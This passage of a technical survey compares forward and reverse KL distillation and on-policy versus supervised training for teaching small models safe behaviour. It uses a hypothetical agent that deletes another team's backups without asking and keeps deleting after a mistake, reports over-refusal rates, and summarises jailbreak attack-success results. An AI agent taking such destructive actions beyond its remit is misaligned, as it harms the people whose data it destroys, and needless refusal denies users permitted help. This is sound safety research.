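| Teacher-written or other fixed text | SFT on teacher trajectories; standard supervised distillation | GKD with no student data and reverse KL, as Agarwal and colleagues tested it |
| Student rollouts | The original on-policy form of GKD; *EOPSA* | MiniLLM; Thinking Machines' OPD; *PolicyAlign* |

The bottom-left cell combines the strong push toward "ask" with prefixes that the student reaches. It requires more from the teacher than the bottom-right cell, because estimating forward KL takes the teacher's own most likely tokens as well as its probability for the student's token.

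*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) varied KL direction and the source of prefixes independently. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, with every teacher and both sources of prefixes. Training on student rollouts raised entropy slightly compared with training on off-policy text, but the effect of KL direction was two to three times as large. So the narrower output of OPD students comes mainly from reverse KL.

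The blog post gives the opposite ranking for forgetting. Its author trained two teachers to fix a bug without rewriting the surrounding code, one by SFT and one by reinforcement learning (RL). SFT damaged the first teacher's general coding, and it scored 0.286 on LiveCodeBench against 0.320 for the RL teacher. The author then used OPD to train a student from each teacher. The SFT teacher's student scored 0.297, above its own teacher, and the RL teacher's student scored 0.314. The author credits on-policy data and considers explanations based on KL direction incomplete. But both students learned through reverse KL, so the experiment can't separate the effect of on-policy data from that of KL direction.

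### Dropping an option and adding one

Forward KL penalizes a student for dropping one of the teacher's rare actions much more heavily than reverse KL does. Suppose the teacher asks about a certain kind of folder 5% of the time and the student drops that option entirely. Reverse KL is then only $\log(1/0.95)=0.051$ nats, while forward KL is infinite because the student gives zero probability to something the teacher does.

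For the opposite mistake, suppose the teacher would delete a folder one time in a million and the student does it 5% of the time. Forward KL is 0.051 nats, because it weights each action by the teacher's probability, and the teacher almost never deletes the folder. Reverse KL is about 0.49 nats.

In practice, a language model never gives a token exactly zero probability, so the table gives the dropped option a probability of one in a million instead of zero. Forward KL is then 0.49 instead of infinite, and the two cases mirror each other. The last two columns give the gradient sizes on the action in question.

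| Mistake | Teacher | Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Forward gradient | Reverse gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped option | 5% | 1 in a million | 0.49 | 0.051 | 0.05 | 0.00001 |
| Added action | 1 in a million | 5% | 0.051 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.52 |

Reverse KL pushes ten times harder than forward KL against the added deletion, but it does almost nothing to restore the dropped question. A useful rule is therefore to use reverse KL to enforce prohibitions and forward KL to preserve rare options. The rule works for prohibitions that the student breaks occasionally, but it fails at the server, where the student deletes 99.9% of the time. Based on the gradients, forward KL is better there at both stopping the deletions and teaching the question.

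### Do the two directions end in the same place?

A student that can match the teacher exactly and trains for long enough will end up asking 90% of the time under either divergence. The final results can differ only if the student can't match the teacher or training stops early.

The usual explanation relies on the first of these. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) illustrates it with a teacher whose distribution has two peaks, or modes, and a student that can form only one. Forward KL makes the student spread out to cover both peaks, so it is called mode-covering or mean-seeking. Reverse KL makes the student fit one peak closely and leave out the other, which is called mode-seeking behavior. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021), a paper on reinforcement learning, adds that gradient descent on reverse KL can leave the student stuck on the worse peak.

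In *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024) report, from both theory and experiments, that neither mode-seeking nor mean-seeking behavior appears when one language model learns from another. A language model has a separate logit for every token, so it can give high probability to several unrelated tokens, whereas a single-peaked curve can't represent two separate peaks. In their account, forward and reverse KL have the same objective and converge after enough passes through the data.

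They also found that developers rarely train for that long, and that early in training the two directions concentrate on different parts of the teacher's distribution. Forward KL concentrates on the head, the few tokens the teacher considers likely. Reverse KL concentrates on the tail, the many tokens it considers unlikely. The gradients in the table are consistent with this, since reverse KL is strongest where the student gives too much probability to a token in the teacher's tail. Wu and colleagues proposed a loss that combines both directions and adjusts their weights during training.

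*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the equivalence between forward and reverse KL holds only if the student has enough capacity and training reaches the exact optimum. Neither is likely when the vocabulary is large and the student is much smaller than its teacher. The paper also warns that reverse KL can stay low while the student matches the teacher poorly on everything except the main token.

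Limited capacity can matter even if the student can represent any distribution at a single prefix. Suppose a small student can't tell another team's folder from its own scratch folder, so it has to use the same probabilities for both, and the two are equally common in training. The teacher deletes the other team's folder one time in a million and the scratch folder 90% of the time. Forward KL is lowest when the student averages the teacher's probabilities and deletes 45% of the time. Reverse KL is lowest when it averages the teacher's log-odds and deletes only 0.3% of the time. The reverse-KL student rarely deletes the other team's folders, but it also asks a needless question about almost every scratch folder.

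The mode-seeking account of reverse KL is a poor guide to what a language model can represent, but it describes fairly well what happens when training is short or the student is weak, both of which are normal in distillation.

### Mixed and Jensen–Shannon objectives

A developer who wants to enforce prohibitions and keep rare options could combine the directions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) does this by comparing each model with the average of the two distributions:

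$$\mathrm{JSD}=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\|m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(\pi_T+\pi_\theta)$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) never exceeds 0.69 nats, so a token to which one model gives zero probability can't make the loss infinite. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) says JSD may be a more stable compromise between forward and reverse KL, though computing it over a full vocabulary takes a lot of compute. Agarwal and colleagues use a more general version with a weight $\beta$, which behaves like forward KL when $\beta$ is near 0 and like reverse KL when it is near 1.

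For an action the student rarely takes, JSD gives an even smaller gradient than reverse KL, so calling it a compromise between forward and reverse KL is misleading. At the server prefix, the gradient on "ask" is about 0.0034 under JSD and 0.0091 under reverse KL. Both are small because the student's own probability multiplies them. A plain half-and-half sum of forward and reverse KL gives 0.45, so unlike JSD, it works for teaching the student an action it almost never takes.

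Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, combine forward and reverse KL selectively. On competition mathematics problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained with reverse-KL OPD had an entropy of at least 1.0 nat at only 6.8% of its tokens, compared with 18.5% for its teacher. They also built a toy example with 80 tokens, in which the teacher favors five. The student's most likely token changed about 7 times during training when the teacher strongly preferred those five, and about 84 times when the teacher's probabilities were more even. In the second case, the student's ten most likely tokens never stabilized.

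Their method keeps the reverse-KL update everywhere and adds forward KL at positions where the teacher's entropy is above 0.8 nats. It computes forward KL over only the teacher's 16 most likely tokens, so the student doesn't learn the teacher's long tail of less likely tokens. This raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.0 to 1.8 points over plain OPD, depending on student size. The share of problems that the student solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 1.4 to 5.1 points.

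The entropy threshold would keep the forward term off in the server example, at the prefix where the student needs it. A teacher that asks with probability 0.9 and deletes with probability 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33 nats, and even an equal split between two tokens has only 0.69. The threshold depends on the teacher's entropy and does not measure how far the student is from the teacher.

The gains may also be fragile. In *Condition-Contrastive Extrapolation for On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the entropy-aware method as a baseline for their own method, with the same teacher and two of the same students. With the 1.7-billion-parameter student, it beat plain OPD on four of six benchmarks but was slightly worse on average. With the 0.6-billion-parameter student, it was worse than plain OPD on five of the six.

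### What changing the direction did in capability tests

Agarwal and colleagues made the first broad comparison in 2023, with forward KL, reverse KL and three versions of JSD. In summarization, moving from forward toward reverse KL made the outputs less varied. It often improved them when the student sampled at full randomness, but made little difference when the student always chose its most likely token. In translation, JSD beat both directions, though by less for the larger student. On grade-school arithmetic, forward KL did well with student rollouts, and reverse KL also did well, especially on fixed text.

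Agarwal and colleagues found the clearest difference in instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow many kinds of request. Reverse KL did much better than forward KL there. They suggest that reverse KL helps the student focus on the main behavior an instruction calls for, but they did not test this hypothesis separately.

Results on newer reasoning models are also mixed. Jin and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on its own rollouts with each direction of KL. On 500 mathematics problems, the student scored 67.8% with reverse KL and 67.2% with forward KL. On the 2024 AIME competition, it scored 8.3% with reverse KL and 9.2% with forward KL, a difference of two answers out of 240.

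*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found much larger differences, and which KL direction scored higher depended on the model. On four sets of competition problems, one model averaged 57.9% after training with forward KL and 32.0% with reverse KL. Another averaged 65.8% with forward KL and 74.2% with reverse KL. JSD scored in between for both models. Because the results varied this much, a result from one model is weak evidence about another.

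Forward KL on student rollouts has its own failure mode. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) studied a student trained this way on science and medical questions, with 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers. Early in training, the forward KL became small while the teacher's entropy approached 12 nats, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 163,000 tokens. The student had generated text for which the teacher could not predict the next token, and the KL was small because both models' distributions were nearly uniform. Only earlier tokens provided a useful training signal. A developer who monitors only the KL would miss this problem.

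### What it did in safety tests

Two papers argue for reverse KL on safety grounds. *PolicyAlign* says the aim is to keep the student from giving probability to behavior that breaks the policy, and that covering every acceptable answer matters less. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) argues that reverse KL drives the model toward one explicit way of refusing. It also limits the penalty to 50 tokens associated with refusal, so that safety training disturbs other abilities less.

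Both arguments make sense for chat, where a single form of refusal is a safe answer to most harmful requests. But an agent's safe behavior includes things it has to do, such as asking the owner or reporting a mistake, and a student can stop deleting without learning to do any of them.

The experiments that changed only the KL direction gave conflicting results. All used chat or reasoning models and student rollouts. In the table, a lower percentage is better.

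| Experiment | Model and measure | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, harmful answers | 11.8% | 13.6% | 15.4% (half-and-half sum) |
| Fu and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, over-refusal | 10.3% | 8.5% | 6.4% (half-and-half sum) |
| *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) | Qwen3-8B, attack success on MultiJail | 12.8% | 10.0% | 10.9% (JSD) |
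| *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* | Qwen3-8B, attack success on PKU-SafeRLHF | 9.5% | 7.6% | 8.0% (JSD) |
| *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* | Llama-3-8B, attack success on MultiJail | 2.7% | 2.0% | 2.4% (JSD) |
| *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* | Llama-3-8B, attack success on PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.8% | 1.8% | 2.6% (JSD) |

In Fu and colleagues' ablation, the forward-KL student gave the fewest harmful answers and refused the most harmless requests. The researchers used an equally weighted sum of forward and reverse KL for their main experiments because they wanted to train caution and helpfulness equally, and because users notice needless refusals most. The sum gave more harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests than either direction alone. Either the two directions interact in a way the ablation doesn't explain, or differences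 of two or three points are within the noise of a single small model.

The multilingual experiments transferred a model's safety from widely used languages to ones with less training data. Reverse KL gave the lowest attack success in all four comparisons, and JSD came second each time. This evidence is more consistent, although attack success doesn't measure whether the reverse-KL students also refused more harmless requests. *EOPSA* instead found that forward KL gave the best average of safety and reasoning, ahead of reverse KL, JSD and sampled-token scoring. It computed the three divergences over 512 candidate tokens per position.

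The direction of the KL may matter little in these tests partly because chat models already refuse many harmful requests before any further safety training. If a student refuses 30% of the time and the teacher 90%, the gradient on the refusal is 0.60 under forward KL and 0.64 under reverse KL. If the student instead starts at 0.1%, the rate at which the server student asks, the gradient is 99 times larger under forward KL. None of these safety experiments isolates an action that rare, so their mixed results are weak evidence about an agent that has almost never stopped to ask.

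## Why can a student copy safe trajectories and still act unsafely on its own?

SFT can teach the student to ask about the backups at the prefix where the safe teacher asks. In use, though, the student writes its own commands, and each one becomes part of the next prefix. One wrong command can put it in a situation that appears in none of the teacher's trajectories.

### After the first deletion

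On the shared server, the teacher's trajectories don't show what to do after a wrong deletion. Suppose SFT has taught the student to ask most of the time, but in one run it deletes the first folder without asking, and the server confirms the deletion. In the teacher's trajectories, a confirmation follows a safe step, and the teacher then moves on to the next directory. The student may do the same and delete the next folder instead of stopping to report the mistake. Filtering can make this worse, because a filter that keeps only clean runs removes any run in which the teacher deleted something by mistake and then reported it.

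Small error rates also add up over a long run. If the student has a 1% chance of departing from the teacher's behavior at each step, the chance of at least one departure in 50 steps is $1-0.99^{50}\approx 0.39$. Many departures are harmless, such as listing directories in a different order. The damage depends on whether the student returns to the teacher's behavior. On average, it spends 0.5 of the 50 steps departing from that behavior if it always returns after one step, and 10.9 if it never returns. Over 100 steps, these averages rise to 1 and 37.2.

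This faster-than-linear growth is called compounding error. A mistake changes what the student sees next, and the unfamiliar input makes further mistakes likely. Thinking Machines considers the problem most serious for long sequences. Language model researchers call the underlying mismatch exposure bias, because the model trains on histories that someone else wrote and then has to continue its own.

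### How fast errors can grow

Researchers in imitation learning studied this problem in games and robotics. They call training on an expert's recorded actions behavior cloning, and SFT on teacher trajectories is behavior cloning with a language model. In 2010, Ross and Bagnell proved a limit on how much worse than the expert the learner can do. Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert with probability $\varepsilon$, averaged over the situations the expert meets, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over a run of $H$ steps, called the horizon,

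$$\text{extra cost}\le H^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of $H$ comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps a mistake can spoil. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $H=50$, the limit is 25, half of the highest possible cost.

Some tasks do reach this maximum rate of growth. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen. In it, a model that errs 1% of the time when it sees the correct history would make about 9.4 mistakes in 50 predictions from its own history. Checking the student's loss on held-out teacher trajectories would not reveal the problem, because those trajectories also contain only the teacher's history.

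Ross and colleagues' experiments show why more expert data may not help. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a controller learned to steer from a human driver's laps. Extra laps did not reduce how often the kart fell off the track, because they were very similar and taught the controller little about recovering from its mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The learner often got stuck against an obstacle because the expert had never been in that position.

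A student that has already deleted a folder is in a similar position, and more trajectories without mistakes would not show it what to do. The comparison is limited because the game controllers were simple linear models, whereas a language model was trained on a lot of text about admitting mistakes and may report one without an example from the teacher.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' solution was an algorithm called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which works in rounds:

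1. The expert performs the task, and the program records each situation with the action the expert took.
2. A policy trains on all the records so far.
3. The new policy performs the task. For each situation it reaches, the expert gives the action it would have taken, and the program adds the pair to the records.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

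In step 3, the expert can also take some of the actions, so that a weak early policy doesn't fill the records with situations a better policy would never reach.

When the student deletes the first folder on the server, DAgger asks the teacher what to do next and adds the answer, "stop and report the deletion", to the training data. In the racing game, the kart trained with DAgger never fell off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 data points each. The Mario learner traveled about 3,000 units on average in levels roughly 4,250 units long, much farther than a learner trained with behavior cloning.

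The gain was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where accuracy per character rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. In that task, an earlier prediction affects only a small part of the next input. An agent's earlier actions stay in its prefix and can change the server, so its task is more like the games.

DAgger's guarantee replaces one factor of $H$ with a constant $u$:

$$\text{extra cost}\le u\,H\,\varepsilon_N+\text{a constant}$$

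Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on all the situations encountered in training, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. If the expert can recover from the mistake within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $H$.

On the server, the expert can't restore deleted backups. If the other team suffers from the loss for the rest of the run, $u$ grows with $H$, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the one for behavior cloning. Training on what happens after the deletion can limit further damage, but the student still has to learn not to delete the first folder, a decision that the teacher's trajectories do cover.

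Thinking Machines cites DAgger as an inspiration for its on-policy distillation (OPD). Both methods train in situations that the student reaches, but DAgger records the expert's action there, so the student sees the right action even if it would never have tried it. Sampled-token OPD makes a second deletion less likely but doesn't show the student the report it should make instead. OPD with forward KL on student rollouts is therefore closer to DAgger.

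DAgger also trains on all past records, while OPD usually updates on fresh rollouts and then discards them. The proof of DAgger's guarantee assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point, but a language model's loss isn't strongly convex. The guarantee therefore gives us reason to expect that OPD will help with compounding error, but doesn't prove it.

### The case for plain imitation

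The horizon-squared limit looks like a strong argument against SFT for agents with long runs. But Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that much of the penalty disappears with the log loss, which is the loss that SFT already uses. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same situation, they prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{lost reward}\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

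$R$ is the highest total reward possible in a run, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training could produce, and $n$ is the number of expert trajectories. The length of the run does not appear.

The proof works with whole runs instead of single steps. The SFT loss, summed over a trajectory, measures how likely the student is to make the teacher's entire sequence of choices. With $n$ trajectories, SFT can limit the share of runs that contain any departure from the teacher's choices. That share is the same whether the teacher or the student is acting, because the two behave identically until the first departure. A run with a departure loses at most $R$, even if the student never gets back on course.

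The two results are compatible because they hold different quantities fixed as runs get longer. Ross and Bagnell's formula grows with the square of the horizon if the error per step stays fixed. Under Foster and colleagues' conditions, the limit on departures per run stays fixed, so the error per step can fall. For example, a 39% chance of a departure during a run means about 1% per step over 50 steps, but only about 0.5% over 100. Longer trajectories also give the student more examples.

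Whether this applies to a small agent learning from a safe teacher depends on several conditions.

| Condition | Does it hold for a small safe agent? |
|---|---|
| Training uses the log loss | Yes, in SFT |
| The student uses the same parameters at every step | Yes, in any transformer |
| Total reward per run has a fixed ceiling | Yes, if the developer gives each run one score, such as 1 for safe and 0 for harmful. If every step earns its own reward, the ceiling grows with the run |
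| The student can represent the teacher's policy exactly | Doubtful if the student is much smaller |
| The teacher always takes the same action in the same situation | Not if it samples its tokens. The guarantee then improves with $\sqrt n$ instead of $n$, but with a fixed reward ceiling it still doesn't depend on run length |

The most serious doubt is about the student's size. In Foster and colleagues' experiments, the imitator always had the same architecture as the expert, which guaranteed that it could represent the expert's policy. As the horizon rose from 50 to 500 steps, the imitator's loss of reward hardly grew when it learned to walk in a simulator, and shrank when it learned to play an Atari game.

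The result was different for a small GPT-2 model that had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order, which made more errors on longer sequences. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert's policy becoming more complex, and a rough measure of its complexity did grow with sequence length. A long server clean-up, in which the agent has to remember which folders it created, is more like the bracket task than walking.

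Foster and colleagues prove that when the student can represent the teacher, no method that queries the teacher during training beats behavior cloning for every set of possible policies. But they also construct cases where querying helps a great deal, including one where the teacher's opening move is very hard to copy but a wrong opening is easy to correct. Behavior cloning needs many trajectories to learn the opening, while DAgger, which queries the teacher, learns the correction in a few runs. They call the example somewhat contrived. Still, a small student might fail to learn the teacher's judgment about who owns each folder and yet learn to stop when the server's reply names another team.

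The guarantee is also weak for rare events, because it limits only the average loss over all runs. Suppose one clean-up task in 1,000 contains another team's backups, and deleting them reduces the run's reward from 1 to 0. A student that always deletes the backups loses only 0.001 on average. Even if training could produce only two policies and $\delta$ were 5%, the formula would require about 35,000 trajectories to rule out that student. If half the training tasks contained the backups, it would require about 70. Real students have many more possible policies, so the actual numbers would be much higher, but the comparison shows why it helps to stage the dangerous situation in many training tasks.

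### Why safe behavior transfers poorly to new tasks

Both bodies of theory assume that the student will face the same kinds of task it trained on. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor et al., 2026) studied what happens when it faces new ones. In its experiments, an agent used a web browser to create and update records in a simulated customer relationship management (CRM) system, which companies use to keep track of clients and sales. The agent had to follow seven safety rules, such as warning the user before saving personal information or before entering a phone number with the wrong number of digits.

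Two versions of GPT-5.2 served as teachers, one with the safety rules in its prompt and one with only the task. Each teacher wrote nine trajectories for each of 30 tasks, and the researchers kept only tasks where both teachers succeeded every time. The student, LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct (about 1 billion parameters), never saw the rules. It trained on seven trajectories from each of 24 tasks. The researchers tested it on the other two trajectories from those tasks and on all nine from each of the remaining six. They repeated the experiment with eight random seeds.

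On the 24 training tasks, the safe teacher's student chose a different action from its teacher 16.5% of the time, and the unsafe teacher's student did so 15.8% of the time. On the six new tasks, these rates rose to 25.9% and 16.9%, respectively. Two simulations without language models produced the same pattern.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
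| CRM agent | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| CRM agent | Unsafe | 15.8% | 16.9% |
| Quadcopter flying to a target | Safe (avoids forbidden zones) | 0.006% | 1.4% |
| Quadcopter flying to a target | Safe (withstands outside forces) | 0.007% | 1.9% |
| Quadcopter flying to a target | Unsafe | 0.003% | 0.25% |
| Linear control system | Safe | 0.02% | 40.2% |
| Linear control system | Unsafe | 0.01% | 0.34% |

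The CRM errors are the share of actions that did not exactly match the teacher's. The other errors are squared differences from the teacher's action, relative to that action's size, so they can't be compared with the CRM figures.

Compounding error can't explain the CRM gap, because the student chose each action from a history that the teacher had written. But the gap may overstate the safety problem. Safe trajectories contain warnings in free text, and a correct warning worded differently counts as an error. Some rules apply to only one type of record, so a student may see few examples of them. The test set had only six tasks, and the error rates don't measure how often the student broke a rule when it ran on its own.

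Slutzky and colleagues use control theory to argue that the problem has causes beyond the training method. They analyze a system whose next state is a linear function of its current state and the controller's action. Each task specifies how heavily to penalize different deviations from the target state. For each task, one formula gives the best controller when safety doesn't matter, and another gives the best controller under the worst disturbances the system might face.

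They compare the Lipschitz constants of the two formulas, meaning the largest change in the controller relative to the change in the task. A high constant means that similar tasks can need very different controllers, which makes it hard to infer the right one from examples. Their main theorem is

$$\mathrm{Lip}(\text{safe})\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,\big(2+4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|\big)}\ \mathrm{Lip}(\text{unsafe})$$

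$\|A\|$ measures how strongly the current state carries over to the next, $\|B\|$ how strongly actions affect the state, and $\|R^{-1}\|$ how lightly actions are penalized. Here $R$ is the matrix of action penalties, not a reward ceiling. The factor $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the strongest directions of these effects align. With $\alpha=1$, $\|A\|=0.1$, $\|B\|=0.3$ and $\|R^{-1}\|=1$, the constant is at least 4.2 times as large for the safe controller.

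The theorem applies only to systems that settle down quickly when left alone and whose matrices have a special symmetric structure. For some of these systems, the fraction is less than 1, so the theorem does not show that safety is harder. But in numerical tests, the safe formula consistently had the higher constant, even for systems that did not meet these conditions. The gap on new tasks also appeared when the student learned directly from the correct controllers for 64,000 tasks, so seeing too few actions per task was not the only cause.

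This could apply to an agent working on the server. When asked to clean up a folder, the agent may need to delete the files if it created them, but ask first if another team did. An unsafe agent can delete the files in both cases, while a safe agent has to change its behavior because of a small detail. This is only an analogy, because the theorem covers neither language models nor rules like these.

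### What on-policy training can fix

On-policy training addresses errors caused by the situations the student reaches. It may not help when the student doesn't know which detail of a new task calls for caution, because rollouts on 24 familiar tasks don't necessarily teach it what a different task requires.

Slutzky and colleagues tested only imitation from teacher-written trajectories and explicitly left training through direct interaction with an environment out of their study, so their results don't show that OPD would fail on new tasks. OPD might make it easier to train on a wider range of tasks, because the teacher doesn't have to complete each one. But Slutzky and colleagues doubt that more training on a subset of tasks will be enough, and suggest looking for representations of tasks and safety requirements that simplify the relationship between them.

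A developer can check which problem a student has by giving it teacher-written prefixes from new tasks and looking at its next action. If that action is unsafe, the student's own earlier mistakes are not the cause, because the teacher wrote the earlier steps. If the student acts safely on those prefixes but unsafely in its own rollouts of the same tasks, compounding error is the likelier explanation, and training on its own rollouts is the natural remedy.

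## Which method gave safer models when the two were compared?

Four papers from 2026 compare SFT with on-policy distillation (OPD) as ways to train safe models. In three of them, the on-policy model gave fewer harmful answers on average. In the fourth, plain OPD and SFT gave nearly the same results. All the models answered each request in a single reply without tools, so this is direct evidence about chat and reasoning models but only indirect evidence about an agent on the shared server.

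### Three ways to teach a model to refuse

ThinkSafe trains a model on safety examples that the model wrote itself, so they match its style, yet this training still lowered reasoning scores. Fu and colleagues argue that this remaining safety tax comes from training on fixed text, most of which has no bearing on whether to refuse.

The comparison covered three methods on the same 40,000 requests, some harmful and some harmless. The SafeChain baseline is SFT on the larger model's answers. ThinkSafe is SFT on the model's own answers. The model is told to refuse only when the request is harmful, and a classifier called Llama Guard removes any of those answers that are still unsafe. OPSA, the on-policy method, trains the student on its own rollouts, and the teacher is a frozen copy of the student that reads a privileged context.

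The context for harmful requests tells the copy that its "only allowed action is to refuse", and rules out safer versions, academic discussion and partial help. The context for harmless requests tells it to answer fully and forbids disclaimers. OPSA therefore needs every training request to be labelled harmful or harmless. A developer could not label the server task this way, because whether a deletion is harmful depends on what the agent finds in the folder.

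Fu and colleagues chose the context for harmful requests by its teacher flip rate, which they define as the share of harmful requests on which a context turns the frozen copy's unsafe answer into a safe one. Measuring this rate requires no training. The rate can't exceed the share of requests that the model answers unsafely on its own, so it is useful for ranking contexts for one model but not for comparing models.

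The teacher was less effective when its context was weaker. One mild sentence, telling a "responsible model" to refuse silently, flipped 11% of the answers of the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, while the context used in the main experiments flipped 77.5%. Fu and colleagues trained students with each context, using 96 harmful requests and varying numbers of harmless ones. The student trained with the mild sentence still gave harmful answers to 73% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard test, compared with 5% for the student trained with the stronger context.

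Over-refusal rose with stronger contexts in Fu and colleagues' detailed results, although they report no matching increase. On WildBenign, a set of harmless requests, Qwen3-0.6B refused 0.3% with the mild sentence and 23.5% with the strong context. Refusal rates for the other two models in this test rose from 0% to 19% and from 4% to about 17%. The results varied a lot between runs, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The flip rate doesn't measure this increase because it counts only harmful requests.

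### What OPSA gained and where it lost

Fu and colleagues trained five models, three from Qwen3 (0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters) and two from DeepSeek-R1-Distill (1.5 and 8 billion). The table averages their results. The rate of harmful answers is the mean of three tests (HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak), and the rate of needless refusals is the mean of two (WildBenign and XSTest, whose harmless requests sound dangerous). The safety score is 100 minus the mean of all five rates. The reasoning score is the mean of five tests of mathematics, science and coding.

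| Training | Harmful answers | Needless refusals | Safety score | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 0.7% | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| SafeChain | 41.3% | 1.6% | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 17.2% | 9.9% | 85.7 | 64.8 |
| OPSA | 12.5% | 7.0% | 89.7 | 67.9 |

OPSA beat ThinkSafe by 4.00 points on safety and 3.04 on reasoning. The safety tax, meaning the drop in reasoning score caused by safety training, was 0.4 points for OPSA, 3.5 for ThinkSafe and 4.5 for SafeChain. SafeChain also raised Qwen3-8B's harmfulness rate from 27.3% to 34.0%.

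The averages hide a good deal of variation between models.

| Model | Harmful answers, ThinkSafe | Harmful answers, OPSA | Needless refusals, ThinkSafe | Needless refusals, OPSA | Safety gain | Reasoning gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.02% | 15.42% | 14.76% | 6.41% | +5.49 | +3.66 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.84% | 3.92% | 4.61% | 11.86% | +3.05 | +4.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.12% | 1.92% | 8.13% | 6.17% | +0.30 | +3.27 |
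| R1-Distill-1.5B | 42.02% | 32.33% | 13.89% | 6.30% | +8.85 | +3.33 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 10.02% | 8.76% | 7.97% | 4.05% | +2.32 | +0.70 |

On Qwen3-8B, the ThinkSafe student gave fewer harmful answers than the OPSA student on all three tests, though by a point or less. On Qwen3-1.7B, the OPSA student refused 20.8% of the harmless requests in WildBenign, compared with 7.6% for ThinkSafe, so part of OPSA's large drop in harmful answers came with extra caution. ThinkSafe also did better on WildJailbreak with R1-Distill-8B (7.9% compared with 12.7% for OPSA), on XSTest with three of the five models, and on one of the two coding tests with two models.

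The 0.30-point gain on Qwen3-8B is best read as a tie, because several choices make small differences hard to trust. Fu and colleagues trained each model with one random seed and reported the training epoch with the best safety score, which they calculated from the same tests they reported. They also appear to have measured flip rates on HarmBench, which is one of those tests. Llama Guard filtered ThinkSafe's training data and then judged the answers from every method.

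OPSA's advantage is better supported on small models. It scored higher than ThinkSafe at every training-set size tested, from 10% to 100% of the data, on both Qwen3-0.6B and R1-Distill-1.5B, by an average of 6.6 and 7.6 points respectively. When Fu and colleagues varied the number of harmful requests and their ratio to harmless ones, OPSA did better in 46 of 48 comparisons on the same two models.

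They also tried four kinds of attack that adapt to get around refusals. The table gives the average attack success rate over the five models.

| Test | No training | ThinkSafe | OPSA | Models where OPSA did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanJailbreaks | 47.2% | 14.5% | 15.1% | 3 of 5 |
| Prefilling | 36.3% | 6.4% | 1.3% | 5 of 5 |
| PAP-top5 | 16.4% | 6.0% | 5.3% | 3 of 5, with one tie |
| PAIR | 42.8% | 21.8% | 22.0% | 2 of 5 |

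OPSA had the lower rate in 13 of the 20 cases. The gain is large and consistent only on Prefilling. Fu and colleagues connect this gain to the first few tokens of a reply, where the safety context changes the model's probabilities most. On PAIR, OPSA did worse with Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B and R1-Distill-8B.

A model with a low average attack success rate can still produce many kinds of harm if an attacker tries repeatedly. On HumanJailbreaks, the rate for Qwen3-8B was only 1.4% after ThinkSafe and 0.7% after OPSA. But with 339 attempts at each harmful task, at least one attempt worked on 90.6% of the tasks after ThinkSafe and 61.6% after OPSA. By this measure, OPSA did better in 14 of the 20 cases.

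### A gap that appeared only after further training

Shang and colleagues tested whether safety lasts when someone later trains the model on something else. Their teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, the model with safety built into pretraining, and their main student was SmolLM2-1.7B, its counterpart with ordinary pretraining. The student trained on its own rollouts in one arm and on text the teacher wrote in the other. Both arms also put 30% of the training objective on ordinary instruction-following data, which included two safety datasets.

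Afterwards, Shang and colleagues fine-tuned every model for one pass through GSM8K, a harmless set of grade-school arithmetic problems. The table gives the average attack success rate on four sets of harmful requests before and after this fine-tuning.

| Model | Before | After | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM-1.7B itself, after ordinary safety training | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.42% |
| Student with ordinary safety training only | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.00% |
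| Student, OPD from an ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.12% |
| Student, off-policy distillation from SafeLM-1.7B | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.51% |
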